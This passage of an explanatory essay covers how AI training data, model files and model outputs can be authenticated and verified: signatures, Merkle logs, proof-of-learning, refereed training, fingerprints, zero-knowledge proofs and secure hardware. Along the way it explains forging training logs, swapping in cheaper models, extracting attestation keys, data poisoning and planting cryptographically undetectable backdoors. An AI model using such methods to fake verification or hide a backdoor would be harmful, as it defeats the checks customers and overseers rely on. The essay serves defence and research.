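A small example shows how RSA, the oldest signature scheme in wide use, works. The public key consists of 8,051, which is the product of the primes 83 and 97, and the exponent 5. If a document's hash is 3,388, its signature is 10. Anyone can check this by computing 10⁵, which is 100,000, and dividing by 8,051, which leaves a remainder of 3,388. To find the signature, the signer raises 3,388 to the power 3,149 and takes the remainder after dividing by 8,051. Working out the exponent 3,149 requires the two primes. Real keys use numbers of about 617 digits,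 and anyone who factors one can forge its owner's signature on any document and pass every signature check.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes. To link the key to a particular newspaper, for example, a reader also needs a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority about whose key it is. Someone must then vouch for the authority's own key. In practice, browsers and other programs come with a list of authorities that their makers have decided to trust.

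### Merkle trees and public logs

A list of hashes for a billion documents takes 32 gigabytes. A Merkle tree reduces it to a single hash. A program hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any document changes the root.

The tree also allows short proofs that a document belongs to the collection. To prove that the third of eight documents is included, someone supplies the hash of the fourth, the hash covering the first two, and the hash covering the last four. The checker hashes the third document, combines the result with these hashes in order, and checks whether the final hash equals the root. Doubling the collection adds one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, a proof for one document among a billion takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

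Proving that a document is absent is harder. The developer can sort the documents by hash and show two adjacent entries that the missing document would fall between, but someone must first have checked that the whole list is in order. Even then, the proof rules out only an exact copy, because one extra space gives a different hash. The root also doesn't show whether a developer trained a model on this collection. Showing that requires a proof about the computation.

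A public append-only log is a growing Merkle tree whose operator adds entries at the end and regularly signs and publishes the new root. For any two roots, the operator can give a short proof that the later log contains every entry of the earlier one, unchanged and in the same order, so nobody can delete or backdate an entry unnoticed. A dishonest operator could still show different roots to different people, so independent observers need to compare the roots they receive. Browsers use such logs so that a website's owner can find out when an authority issues a certificate it should not have, though the log doesn't stop the authority from issuing it.

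### Hash lists for training data

Publishing hashes with a list of web addresses defeats the expired-domain attack, because a substituted picture will not match the hash the curator recorded. A certificate would not stop this attack, because an authority will issue a genuine one to whoever now controls the domain. Hashes do not help against false edits to Wikipedia timed just before a snapshot, because the curator would hash the false version.

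A hash check also rejects pictures that have changed harmlessly. Websites resize pictures, compress them again and add watermarks. Carlini and colleagues could measure the loss on Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures, because they had access to the originals. About 2.9 million of the web addresses still returned a picture, but only 1.1 million pictures had the original hash. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the pictures still available.

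Curators could reduce the loss with perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when a picture is resized, but these are much easier to fool. In 2021, researchers made unrelated pictures with the same NeuralHash value within weeks of extracting the algorithm from Apple's software. For text, a developer can keep some pages by stripping out menus and advertisements before hashing, but each rule about what to ignore gives an attacker somewhere to make changes undetected.

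### Signed models and media

Model files suit hashing better than web pages, since nobody has an innocent reason to alter a published checkpoint. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, and the same method works for datasets. A company that downloads a signed model can tell that it has the publisher's version, but the signature would be just as valid if the publisher had trained a backdoor into the model.

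The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains a provenance standard for pictures, video and sound. Under it, a camera or editing program records which device made the file, what edits were made and whether an AI tool generated any of it. It adds a hash of the content and signs the whole record. The next program to edit the file adds its own signed record, which refers to the earlier one.

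Leica sold the first camera with C2PA signing in 2023, Google added it to the Pixel 10 phone in 2025, and OpenAI attaches C2PA records to generated images. But these records don't reliably reach viewers. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was not real. Genuine pictures lose their records too, so a missing record is weak evidence about whether a picture is real.

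A valid C2PA record can accompany a fake picture. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after the photographer Adam Horshack used the multiple-exposure mode to make it sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon can fix that fault, but no software update will stop somebody from photographing a fake picture on a screen, and the camera will correctly sign the result as a photograph it took.

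Governments have begun to recommend these tools for AI. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *AI Data Security*. The guidance advises developers to check hashes, to sign the datasets used for training and fine-tuning, and to have anyone who revises the data sign the revision. It also recommends recording provenance in a signed, append-only ledger. The guidance is voluntary, and figures on how many developers follow it are scarce. Apart from the dataset maintainers who adopted hash lists, most visible adoption is in model files and media, where one company controls the product.

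### False statements, stolen keys and cheap identities

Blockchain developers call the gap between a signed statement and a true one the oracle problem. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers check, and a program on it can verify signatures and sums reliably. But a program that pays out when it rains in Paris needs an outside source, called an oracle, to report the rain, and it has to accept whatever the oracle signs. Many systems take the median of several oracles so that a few dishonest ones can't move the result far, but this doesn't help if all the oracles rely on the same faulty rain gauge.

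Training data has the same problem on a larger scale, since every signed page is in effect an oracle's report about something. One reader who commented on the data integrity essay at Schneier on Security asked why it matters that information arrived unaltered if its source is unauthenticated, and added that even an authenticated source needs something more, such as a reputation.

Signatures also fail when the wrong person has the key. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at about 25 organisations, including the US State Department. Keeping keys in special hardware helps, but an attacker with enough money can still extract them. Garrett (2026) guesses in *What do we do with keys?* that extracting one from a computer's security chip costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most.

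Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software that also works for models, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an email address or a code-hosting account and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The signer's program makes a new key, signs the file and deletes the key. A public log or a signed timestamp shows that the file was signed within those ten minutes.

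*No, not RSA-2048*, published in December 2026 by the software security company Chainguard, describes how an attacker could have got around this with one stolen login token. To check a type of signature called Ed25519, a program multiplies the public key by a number that depends on the message. One special public key behaves like zero, so the product is the same for every message, and a single fixed signature is valid for all of them. Sigstore accepted that key. Because the signature never changed, a timestamp from the original ten minutes also matched every later file, and the attacker could have kept signing indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the fault on the day Chainguard reported it. According to Chainguard, tests of the separate parts had missed the problem because neither this special case of Ed25519 nor the timestamping was broken on its own.

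An attacker can create new identities instead of stealing existing ones. A laptop can generate 10,000 key pairs in seconds, so 10,000 reviews signed with different keys may all come from one person. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Requiring a payment or a passport for each identity makes the attack harder, but it also excludes honest people who can't or won't provide one.

Most useful text has no signature. A website proves its identity when a browser or crawler connects to it, but it doesn't sign the page itself, so the crawler's owner can't later prove to a third party what the crawler received. Anyone who trains on a web archive has to trust the archive's record of what each site served. A developer who accepted only signed text would lose most of the web, along with nearly every book and newspaper from before such signatures existed.

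### Tracing and excluding bad data

Provenance records can be useful even when they don't prove that data is true. In an essay, Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer call for an auditable trail that shows where data came from and how people used it. Such a trail is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a developer discovers three poisoned documents in a corpus of 155 million, and the corpus records each document's source, date and hash, the developer can find and remove everything else from the same publisher. The developer can also send the hashes to other developers, who can search their own collections in minutes. Without those records, the developer would have to search for other poisoned documents by their content, which an attacker can vary.

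Authentic signatures did not prevent an attack on open-source software, but records of who contributed what helped people respond to it. In early 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of the Linux operating system. Jia Tan had made useful contributions for more than two years and become a maintainer, so the signatures on the malicious releases were authentic. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while investigating slightly slow logins. Once people knew which account was responsible, they could find and review everything it had contributed to this and other projects.

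Tracing works less well for model training. Removing a document from a corpus does not remove its effect from a model already trained on it, and retraining a large model is expensive. An attacker can also spread 250 pages over 250 unrelated domains, so that finding one does not help find the others. Accountability is also limited, because someone who signs false pages with a newly created key risks nothing, whereas a newspaper would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Records of origin are therefore most useful for established publishers, hired contributors and model suppliers, all of whom have something to lose. These records could also supply verified source labels for a model to learn from, although models currently make poor use of such labels.

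### The cryptanalysis of 2026

In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and factored an 896-bit number set as a public challenge. This was the second factoring record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

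By a standard formula, the work needed to factor a number N with the fastest published method for ordinary computers grows roughly as exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)). This gives a rough estimate that a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one and would take some 900 GPU-years, which a company with a few thousand GPUs could manage in months. A 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard as an 896-bit one and would take on the order of a trillion GPU-years.

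In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to make 1,024-bit RSA keys easier to attack. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that one method forges signatures and the other factors keys, and that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Forging one signature takes four billion queries, according to the headline of Antipov (2026), *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. If a query means a request to the device that holds the key, an attacker sending a thousand a second would need about 46 days, and the owner might well notice.

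Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This news is more serious but much less clear, because they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public.

Outsiders have had to infer the rest, mostly from an NSA advisory of 2 December, which told operators of national security systems to look for several kinds of key, including elliptic-curve keys other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Elliptic-curve signatures use different mathematics from RSA and have smaller keys. The most common curve is P-256, and Ed25519 uses another of about the same size. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had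 thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack.

Chrome's reaction favours Valsorda's reading, at least for P-256. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Garrett tries to work out how weak the curve might be from what Chrome still accepts. Standard estimates had rated P-256 about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA. Chrome will still trust authorities' 2,048-bit RSA keys, so P-256 is presumably now weaker than those. But Chrome will also let individual websites keep P-256 keys, while it refuses 1,024-bit RSA, so P-256 may still be stronger than that. By the rough estimate above, an attack would take between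 900 and a trillion GPU-years, which is a very wide range. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, suspects that the attack takes a lot of computation, because Chrome acted first on the keys most valuable to an attacker.

People also disagree about RSA. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. Given DeepMind's results, that can be true only of long keys. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing on the discovery. His public warning, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), did not distinguish between RSA and elliptic curves.

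| Method | Based on | Typical use with data | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 1,024 bits | Factoring | Old devices and archives | Large organisations could probably forge signatures |
| RSA, 2,048 bits or more | Factoring | Website and software certificates | No published attack comes close; the NSA prefers 3,072 bits |
| P-256 | A 256-bit elliptic curve | Certificates, public logs, Sigstore, some C2PA records | Probably weakened, by an unknown amount |
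| Ed25519 | Another 256-bit curve | Signing software and code changes | Suspected because it resembles P-256 |
| P-384 | A larger curve | Some certificate authorities | The NSA accepts it as a stopgap |
| ML-DSA | Problems about lattices | Little so far | Not affected, according to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| SHA-256 and Merkle trees | Hashing | Hash lists and public logs | No published result affects them |

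ML-DSA is one of the "post-quantum" standards that the US standards agency NIST adopted because quantum computers would break both RSA and elliptic curves if large enough ones were ever built. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that, in the same week as the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical result that weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA, though with no practical attack. Otto linked the result to the warning, but Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the two were unrelated. Valsorda finds the result reassuring because it suggests that the AI companies have been attacking ML-DSA and have found nothing worse. HAWK, a newer post-quantum signature scheme, fared worse under such attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the company had significantly weakened it, though no production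 system was using it.

Replacing the old signatures will take years. NIST plans to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every size after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*), and it has since said that a faster timetable is coming. Ivezic (2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*) reports that post-quantum signatures lag behind post-quantum encryption in products. Valsorda points out that a system with new signatures remains unsafe as long as it accepts any vulnerable key, because a forger will use the weakest one that still works.

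Signature size is another obstacle. A common form of ML-DSA has signatures of 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, so signing a billion documents separately would add 3.3 terabytes. With a Merkle tree, the publisher signs the root once, and each document needs only its 960-byte proof. Google plans to use the same idea for websites in Merkle Tree Certificates.

These results matter little for ordinary web text, which has no signatures to forge. An outsider also wouldn't pay for an expensive attack on a curve when publishing a page costs almost nothing. The results matter more for model files, software packages and licensed datasets, where a forged signature could get a malicious file into many companies at once. They could also undermine one of the remedies for identities that are easy to create, since Hurst found that 21 of the 24 current root keys behind mobile driver's licences use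 P-256.

Someone who works out a P-256 private key in 2028 could sign a dataset and date it 2023, and the signature alone would not reveal the fraud. A hash of the real dataset in a public log would reveal it, if several parties had kept copies of the log's root from before the attack became possible. Developers who hold archives of signed data can still log the files' hashes and sign the files again with ML-DSA, but they need to do both before anyone can forge the original signatures.

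## Proving how a model was trained and run

A signature on a model file shows who released it, and a hash list fixes which data the company claims to have used. But the company may have trained on something else, or may serve customers a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites tests of companies that run the open model Kimi K2 for customers. Some services were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they called outside tools. Either carelessness or fraud can cause this, and a customer who sees only the answers can't easily tell which.

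The most reliable way for a customer to check how a company trained or ran a model is to repeat the whole job and compare the results, but a customer with the resources to do that would have little need for the company. Cheaper options are to repeat a sample of the work, hire a second company and investigate only if the two results differ, require a mathematical proof that the work was done as claimed, or rely on a chip that signs a report of what it ran.

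### Spot checks of a training log

Proof-of-learning relies on a log that the company keeps while it trains. In the original scheme (Jia, Yaghini et al., *Proof-of-Learning*, 2021), the company saves the model's parameters every k steps and records the settings, the order of the training examples and hashes of the data. A verifier later loads a checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier accepts that stretch of the log if the two are within a tolerance δ of each other.

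Jia and colleagues partly wanted to expose people who steal models, since a thief has the finished parameters but not the training log. They argued that faking a log would take at least as much work as training. To save effort, their verifier repeats only the few largest parameter changes in each pass through the data. It chooses the largest because a fake log would probably contain sudden jumps.

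The tolerance is needed because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,010, because it rounds 1,008 up. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and software, so the results of two runs gradually diverge even when nobody cheats.

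Forgers can exploit the verifier's tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed making up the checkpoints and then altering training examples until they seemed to lead from each checkpoint to the next. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues could not get one version of this attack to work, and found that a verifier could stop another by checking shorter stretches of training with a tighter tolerance. But they found a different forgery that needs no training. The forger draws a straight line from a random starting model to the stolen one, reports points along the line as checkpoints, and claims to have used a tiny learning rate.

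Suppose the tolerance is 0.8% of the distance from start to finish. If the thief divides the line into 1,000 equal steps, each covers 0.1%. When the verifier repeats a step at the tiny learning rate, the parameters hardly move, so the result misses the next checkpoint by at most 0.1% of the total distance and passes. Fang and colleagues also fooled the rule about checking the largest changes. Their forger put five large, genuine updates into each pass through the data, so a verifier who checked the five largest saw only genuine ones.

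Setting the tolerance in proportion to the size of each update stopped all the forgeries known at the time. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop every forgery, and they concluded that a proof would require solving open problems about how neural networks learn, such as whether knowing the final parameters reduces the computation needed to find a valid training path to them.

Choosing the stretches at random is another improvement. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the log by publishing hashes, and only then learns which stretches the verifier will repeat. If a share s of the log is fake, the probability that k checks all miss the fake part is about (1 − s)ᵏ. For a log that is 10% fake, that is about 35% with ten checks and less than 5% with 29. In the paper's tests, 31–49% of logs that were 10% fake passed ten checks.

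Ten checks had only a 1.5–12% chance of including any particular stretch of training, so they would probably miss someone who tampered with a single stretch to plant a backdoor. They are much more likely to catch someone who skips a lot of work. Nguyen and colleagues tested models with at most 500,000 parameters and did not test forgeries designed to exploit the tolerance. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining, mostly because the verifier trained a reference model.

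The rounding differences may be less of an obstacle than these schemes assume. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that language models gave bit-for-bit identical results when the type of GPU, the software and the number of requests processed together were the same. A few programs for compressed models were exceptions, because their parallel additions finish in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the rounding of several types of GPU. If a company recorded these three details of each run, the verifier could demand an exact match, which would leave a forger no tolerance to exploit. But the experiments covered only running a model, and training involves further operations.

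### Proving which data went in

A log can show that training took place without showing that the company declared all its data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, called the missing guarantee proof-of-training-data. Their verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, and relies on a model's brief memorisation of what it has just seen. Right after training on a passage, a model predicts it slightly better than similar unseen text, and the advantage then fades. Each checkpoint should therefore show this advantage on the data that the log lists just before it. Checkpoints made by interpolating between two models do not show it.

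Testing 1% of the data this way, together with a check on the random choices in training, took about 1.3% as much compute as the training. For the second check, the company has to compute the model's starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character in the dataset changes both completely, so the company can't pick a convenient starting point or look for a second, innocent dataset that leads to the same model.

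The memorisation test can't detect data that the company leaves out of the log, because the verifier doesn't know what to test. Repeating a suspicious stretch of training can detect such data if there is enough of it. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared programming code to the data for one stretch of training GPT-2, a small language model, the verifier could see the difference. They acknowledge that the method misses small additions and can't yet detect backdoors. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents containing 420,000 tokens planted a simple backdoor. That is less than one of the 18,000 batches that Choi and colleagues' model trained on, each of which contained 491,520 tokens.

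### Two trainers and a referee

A customer can also hire two companies to do the same job. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power can find out which one is wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this older idea, called refereed delegation, to neural networks.

Suppose both companies run 8,000 training steps from the same start and report different final models. Each sends the referee the hashes of 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ, and both companies rerun the 400 steps before it, sending a hash every 20 steps. They then rerun the disputed 20 steps and send a hash after each step. The referee now knows the exact step where they diverged, and each company has repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the original training.

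One step of a large model is still too much work for the referee, so each company also sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, such as a single matrix multiplication. The referee finds an operation for which the two companies report the same inputs but different outputs, carries it out, and rejects whichever company reported the wrong output. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

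If at least one company is honest, the referee always accepts the right result. This requires honest companies' results to match exactly, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every type of GPU. Training a Llama model with about a billion parameters took about 60% more work with this software, so two companies would together do about 3.2 times the work of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation it proves.

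*TAO* (2025) avoids the special software by giving each type of operation its own tolerance. The model still runs at ordinary speed, but a cheat could make changes within the tolerance. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that a refereed protocol is already in commercial use, in an application where the companies compete and so have a reason to expose each other. The method fails if both companies are dishonest and give the same wrong answer, because the referee then has no dispute to investigate. A customer who hires two companies with the same owner, or two that use the same tampered software, gets little protection.

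### Fingerprints of a model's answers

Checking a model's answers is easier than checking its training, because a verifier with a copy of the model can process a finished text in one pass instead of generating it word by word. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a fingerprint with each answer. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers in the model's last internal layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes these numbers and compares them with the fingerprint. Large numbers are the most useful because rounding affects them least.

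When honest providers used different GPUs or software, at most 28 of the 128 numbers had a different order of magnitude. At least 67 did when someone had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, even one to praise tacos. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38, and the method made no errors in their tests. They warn that slight fine-tuning, which an attacker might use to add a backdoor to an existing model, would be much harder to detect.

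*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real use of these fingerprints. Its developers trained a model by reinforcement learning on answers generated by machines they did not control, so the model could have been trained on fake answers. Validators checked the fingerprints, rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones. They can check just a random sample, because the machines' owners do not know which batches will be checked. If faking a batch saves $1 and validators check one in twenty, a penalty above $20 makes cheating unprofitable on average, assuming the check never misses a fake.

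Fingerprints alone don't show that the model wrote the text. A provider can have a cheap model write the answer and then run the expensive model over it once to compute a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues address this by checking the choice of words. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a program picks one using random numbers. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they should pick the same token almost every time, and in tests they matched on over 98% of tokens. A cheaper model would often pick differently. About 300 tokens were enough to detect a model whose parameters had been compressed to four bits each. The provider does no extra work, but the verifier needs a copy of the model, which customers of a closed model don't have.

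### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that, like a hash, ties it to one set of model parameters. It then proves a statement such as "the model behind this commitment gives this output for this input". The verifier can check the proof without a copy of the model or the computing power to run it.

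Such proofs are possible because a few random tests can check a large calculation. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, a verifier can pick a random column r of 1,000 numbers and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes three million. With arithmetic modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, and p can have more than 70 digits. Practical systems use more elaborate tests of this kind, along with commitments that hide the numbers.

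Producing the proof is slow. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving as many steps as the GPT-2 run had (18,000) would take 184 days, even for this model, which is a twelfth the size of GPT-2. Proving time depends heavily on the system's design. zkDL, a 2023 system, reportedly took less than a second per step for a simpler network of about the same size, but these models are tiny by current standards.

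Proofs of a model's answers now work for much larger models. The table also includes ZKAudit, which is another system for proving training, and a general-purpose compiler that turns existing models into a form suitable for proofs.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit (2024) | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
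| General-purpose compiler (2025) | One token of an answer | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass through the model | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | One score on a 512-token test | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Two sources report zkLLM's timings differently. Karvonen and colleagues give 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 for the proof, while Ong and colleagues give 986 seconds for the proof and 803 for checking it. A proof time of 803 seconds fits the zkLLM developers' claim of a proof in under 15 minutes. Ong and colleagues estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days. This is probably too high, because a company can reuse one commitment for many answers and a single pass over a finished text covers all its tokens.

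The last row of the table comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proves how well a finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The company commits to its model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the company proves the model's score on them. Because the commitment comes first, the company can't adjust the model to suit the test. The work needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the company trained the model, but the proof doesn't show how the model was trained, and a test without the trigger will miss a backdoor. The 131 seconds is a sum of separately measured operations, not the time for one complete proof. Committing to a 13-billion-parameter model would take roughly another half hour, once per model.

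*IMMACULATE* (2026) saves money by proving only a few answers. An auditor sends requests like any other customer and asks for proofs only after receiving the replies. Each proof shows how far the reply's underlying probabilities are from those of the advertised model. A small difference could come from rounding, but consistent differences over many requests suggest that the company is running something other than the advertised model.

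These proofs still rely on assumptions. Liang and colleagues' proof works with whole numbers, so it uses a rounded copy of the parameters, which may behave slightly differently from the model customers use. Their commitments also depend on the elliptic curve BLS12-381, which the unpublished findings of Anthropic and OpenAI may or may not affect.

### Secure hardware and its owner

Some processors can sign a statement about which program they are running, called an attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. As the machine starts up, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it. The chip signs the list of hashes and a fresh random number from the customer, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The customer checks the signature, traces the certificate back to the manufacturer and compares the hashes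 with those of the program they expected.

For AI, the processor and the GPU each need to produce a report, and they encrypt the data that passes between them. The program could also add hashes of the training data and the finished model to its report. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip does the ordinary computation and signs a statement about it. In benchmarks on Nvidia's H100, language models have typically run less than 10% slower.

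But customers must trust the chip even when it belongs to the company they suspect. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the signals between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts its memory, but the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result. The researchers recovered an Intel attestation key by watching for repeats while the processor signed something. An attacker with such a key can sign false reports from an unprotected machine. The researchers also showed how to make an AI job appear to be running on a protected Nvidia GPU when it was not.

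Intel and AMD say that their protections do not cover these attacks, which require physical access to the machine. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers or other customers breaking into a cloud service, but it is a serious gap if the suspect owns the data centre. Putting the machines in a building run by a third party that both sides trust would help, though it replaces trust in the company with trust in the third party. Intel's attestation reports also use P-256 signatures, so any weakness in that curve could let an attacker forge reports without physical access.

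### Checking that a model is near the best

A customer may care more about whether a company trained a model well than about how it did so. A few hundred random examples are enough to estimate that a model is wrong 12% of the time. It is much harder to confirm that no other model of the agreed type would be wrong only 5% of the time, because that is a claim about every model of that type.

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied how a verifier with only a few random labelled examples can check a model offered by a prover with plenty of data. If the prover is honest, the verifier should, with high probability, end up with a model whose error is within ε of the best possible. If the prover is dishonest, the verifier should almost never accept a worse one. The prover may lie in any way, but the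 verifier's own examples must be genuine.

For one family of rules, which divide a line into intervals labelled yes or no, verification needs far less data than learning. The prover sends a histogram of how the examples and labels are spread along the line. The verifier can work out the best rule from the histogram, so it only has to check that the histogram is accurate. That takes on the order of √d examples, where d measures how rich the set of rules is, while learning takes on the order of d. With d = 10,000, verification takes hundreds of examples and learning takes tens of thousands, depending on the accuracy required. The reason resembles the birthday problem. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, but it takes more than 2,000 to cover every day of the year. Counting such coincidences in a sample is enough to check whether a distribution is as claimed.

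A second protocol covers cases where learning requires the labels of chosen inputs, but the verifier has only random examples. The verifier asks the prover to label many inputs and hides among them one whose label it already knows. The prover can't tell which one, so it risks being caught if it lies.

The same paper also describes a set of rules for which verification takes nearly as many examples as learning. Saachi Mutreja and Jonathan Shafer later proved that the number of examples needed for verification can never grow more slowly than √d. The method has no practical version for large language models. Its guarantee also concerns average error, so a model with a backdoor could pass if the trigger is rare.

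### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, some models can contain backdoors that experts can't find by examining the finished model. This gives customers more need for a record of how a model was trained.

Their first theorem assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It shows that, for any method of training a classifier, a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored version of the classifier and a secret key to the backdoor. Someone who can only send inputs to the original and backdoored versions has almost no chance of finding an input on which the two differ with any feasible amount of computation. But the trainer can use the key to change any input slightly and get whatever answer they want. The backdoored classifier treats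 some minor details of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the trainer's chosen answer. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature.

An inspector who could read the parameters might notice the part that checks signatures. The second theorem covers inspectors with this access, but only for certain simple models. One of these models, based on random Fourier features, computes many waves of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input and g and b are random. Training sets only how the waves are combined. An honest trainer draws each g from a bell curve. The attacker picks a secret direction s and draws each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input shifts every wave by almost exactly half a cycle, which reverses its sign and flips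 the classifier's answer.

Detecting the secret direction is a problem called continuous learning with errors. If this problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell the two models apart, even with all the parameters and the training data. The attacker uses the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a record of training has to fix those numbers too. Choi and colleagues derive the starting parameters from a hash of the dataset, which would make this attack much harder. In Verde, the customer specifies the starting parameters.

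The second theorem does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model trained in the usual way. In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result to more general neural networks, but only for networks that the trainer deliberately scrambles before delivering them. The theorems also do not imply that every backdoor is undetectable, since most attackers do not build theirs around a cryptographic problem.

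A customer may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and two colleagues showed this in 2024 for tasks where the right answers follow a known kind of pattern. Suppose the right answer f(x) is a linear function with f(0) = 0. To get the answer for a suspicious input x, the customer picks a large random r, asks the model about x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Correct answers give f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x), and adding r scrambles any trigger in x. This doesn't work for writing an essay or a computer program, where the right answers follow no such simple rule.

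### Honest training on poisoned data

All four ways of checking a company's work compare what it did with what it said it would do, so a model trained on poisoned data can pass them all if the company declared that data. Suppose a company unknowingly collects 250 poisoned documents from the web and trains exactly as promised. A verifier who repeats any part of the logged training gets the same checkpoints. A second company training on the same data gets the same backdoor, so the referee has no disagreement to settle. The company could prove every step in zero knowledge, and a secure chip would sign an accurate report.

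In the SciCheck experiments, the spot checks rejected every run in which the trainer had altered labels, even when only a tenth were changed, because the labels no longer matched the declared dataset. If the same wrong labels had been in the declared dataset from the start, the verifier would have used them too, and the runs would have passed.

Once someone found the poisoned documents, a verified record would show which of the company's models had trained on them, and the company could not deny this to its customers. But finding them requires checking whether the documents are accurate, or what they cause a model to do.

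## Rewards checked by a program, and what models learn from the checker's mistakes

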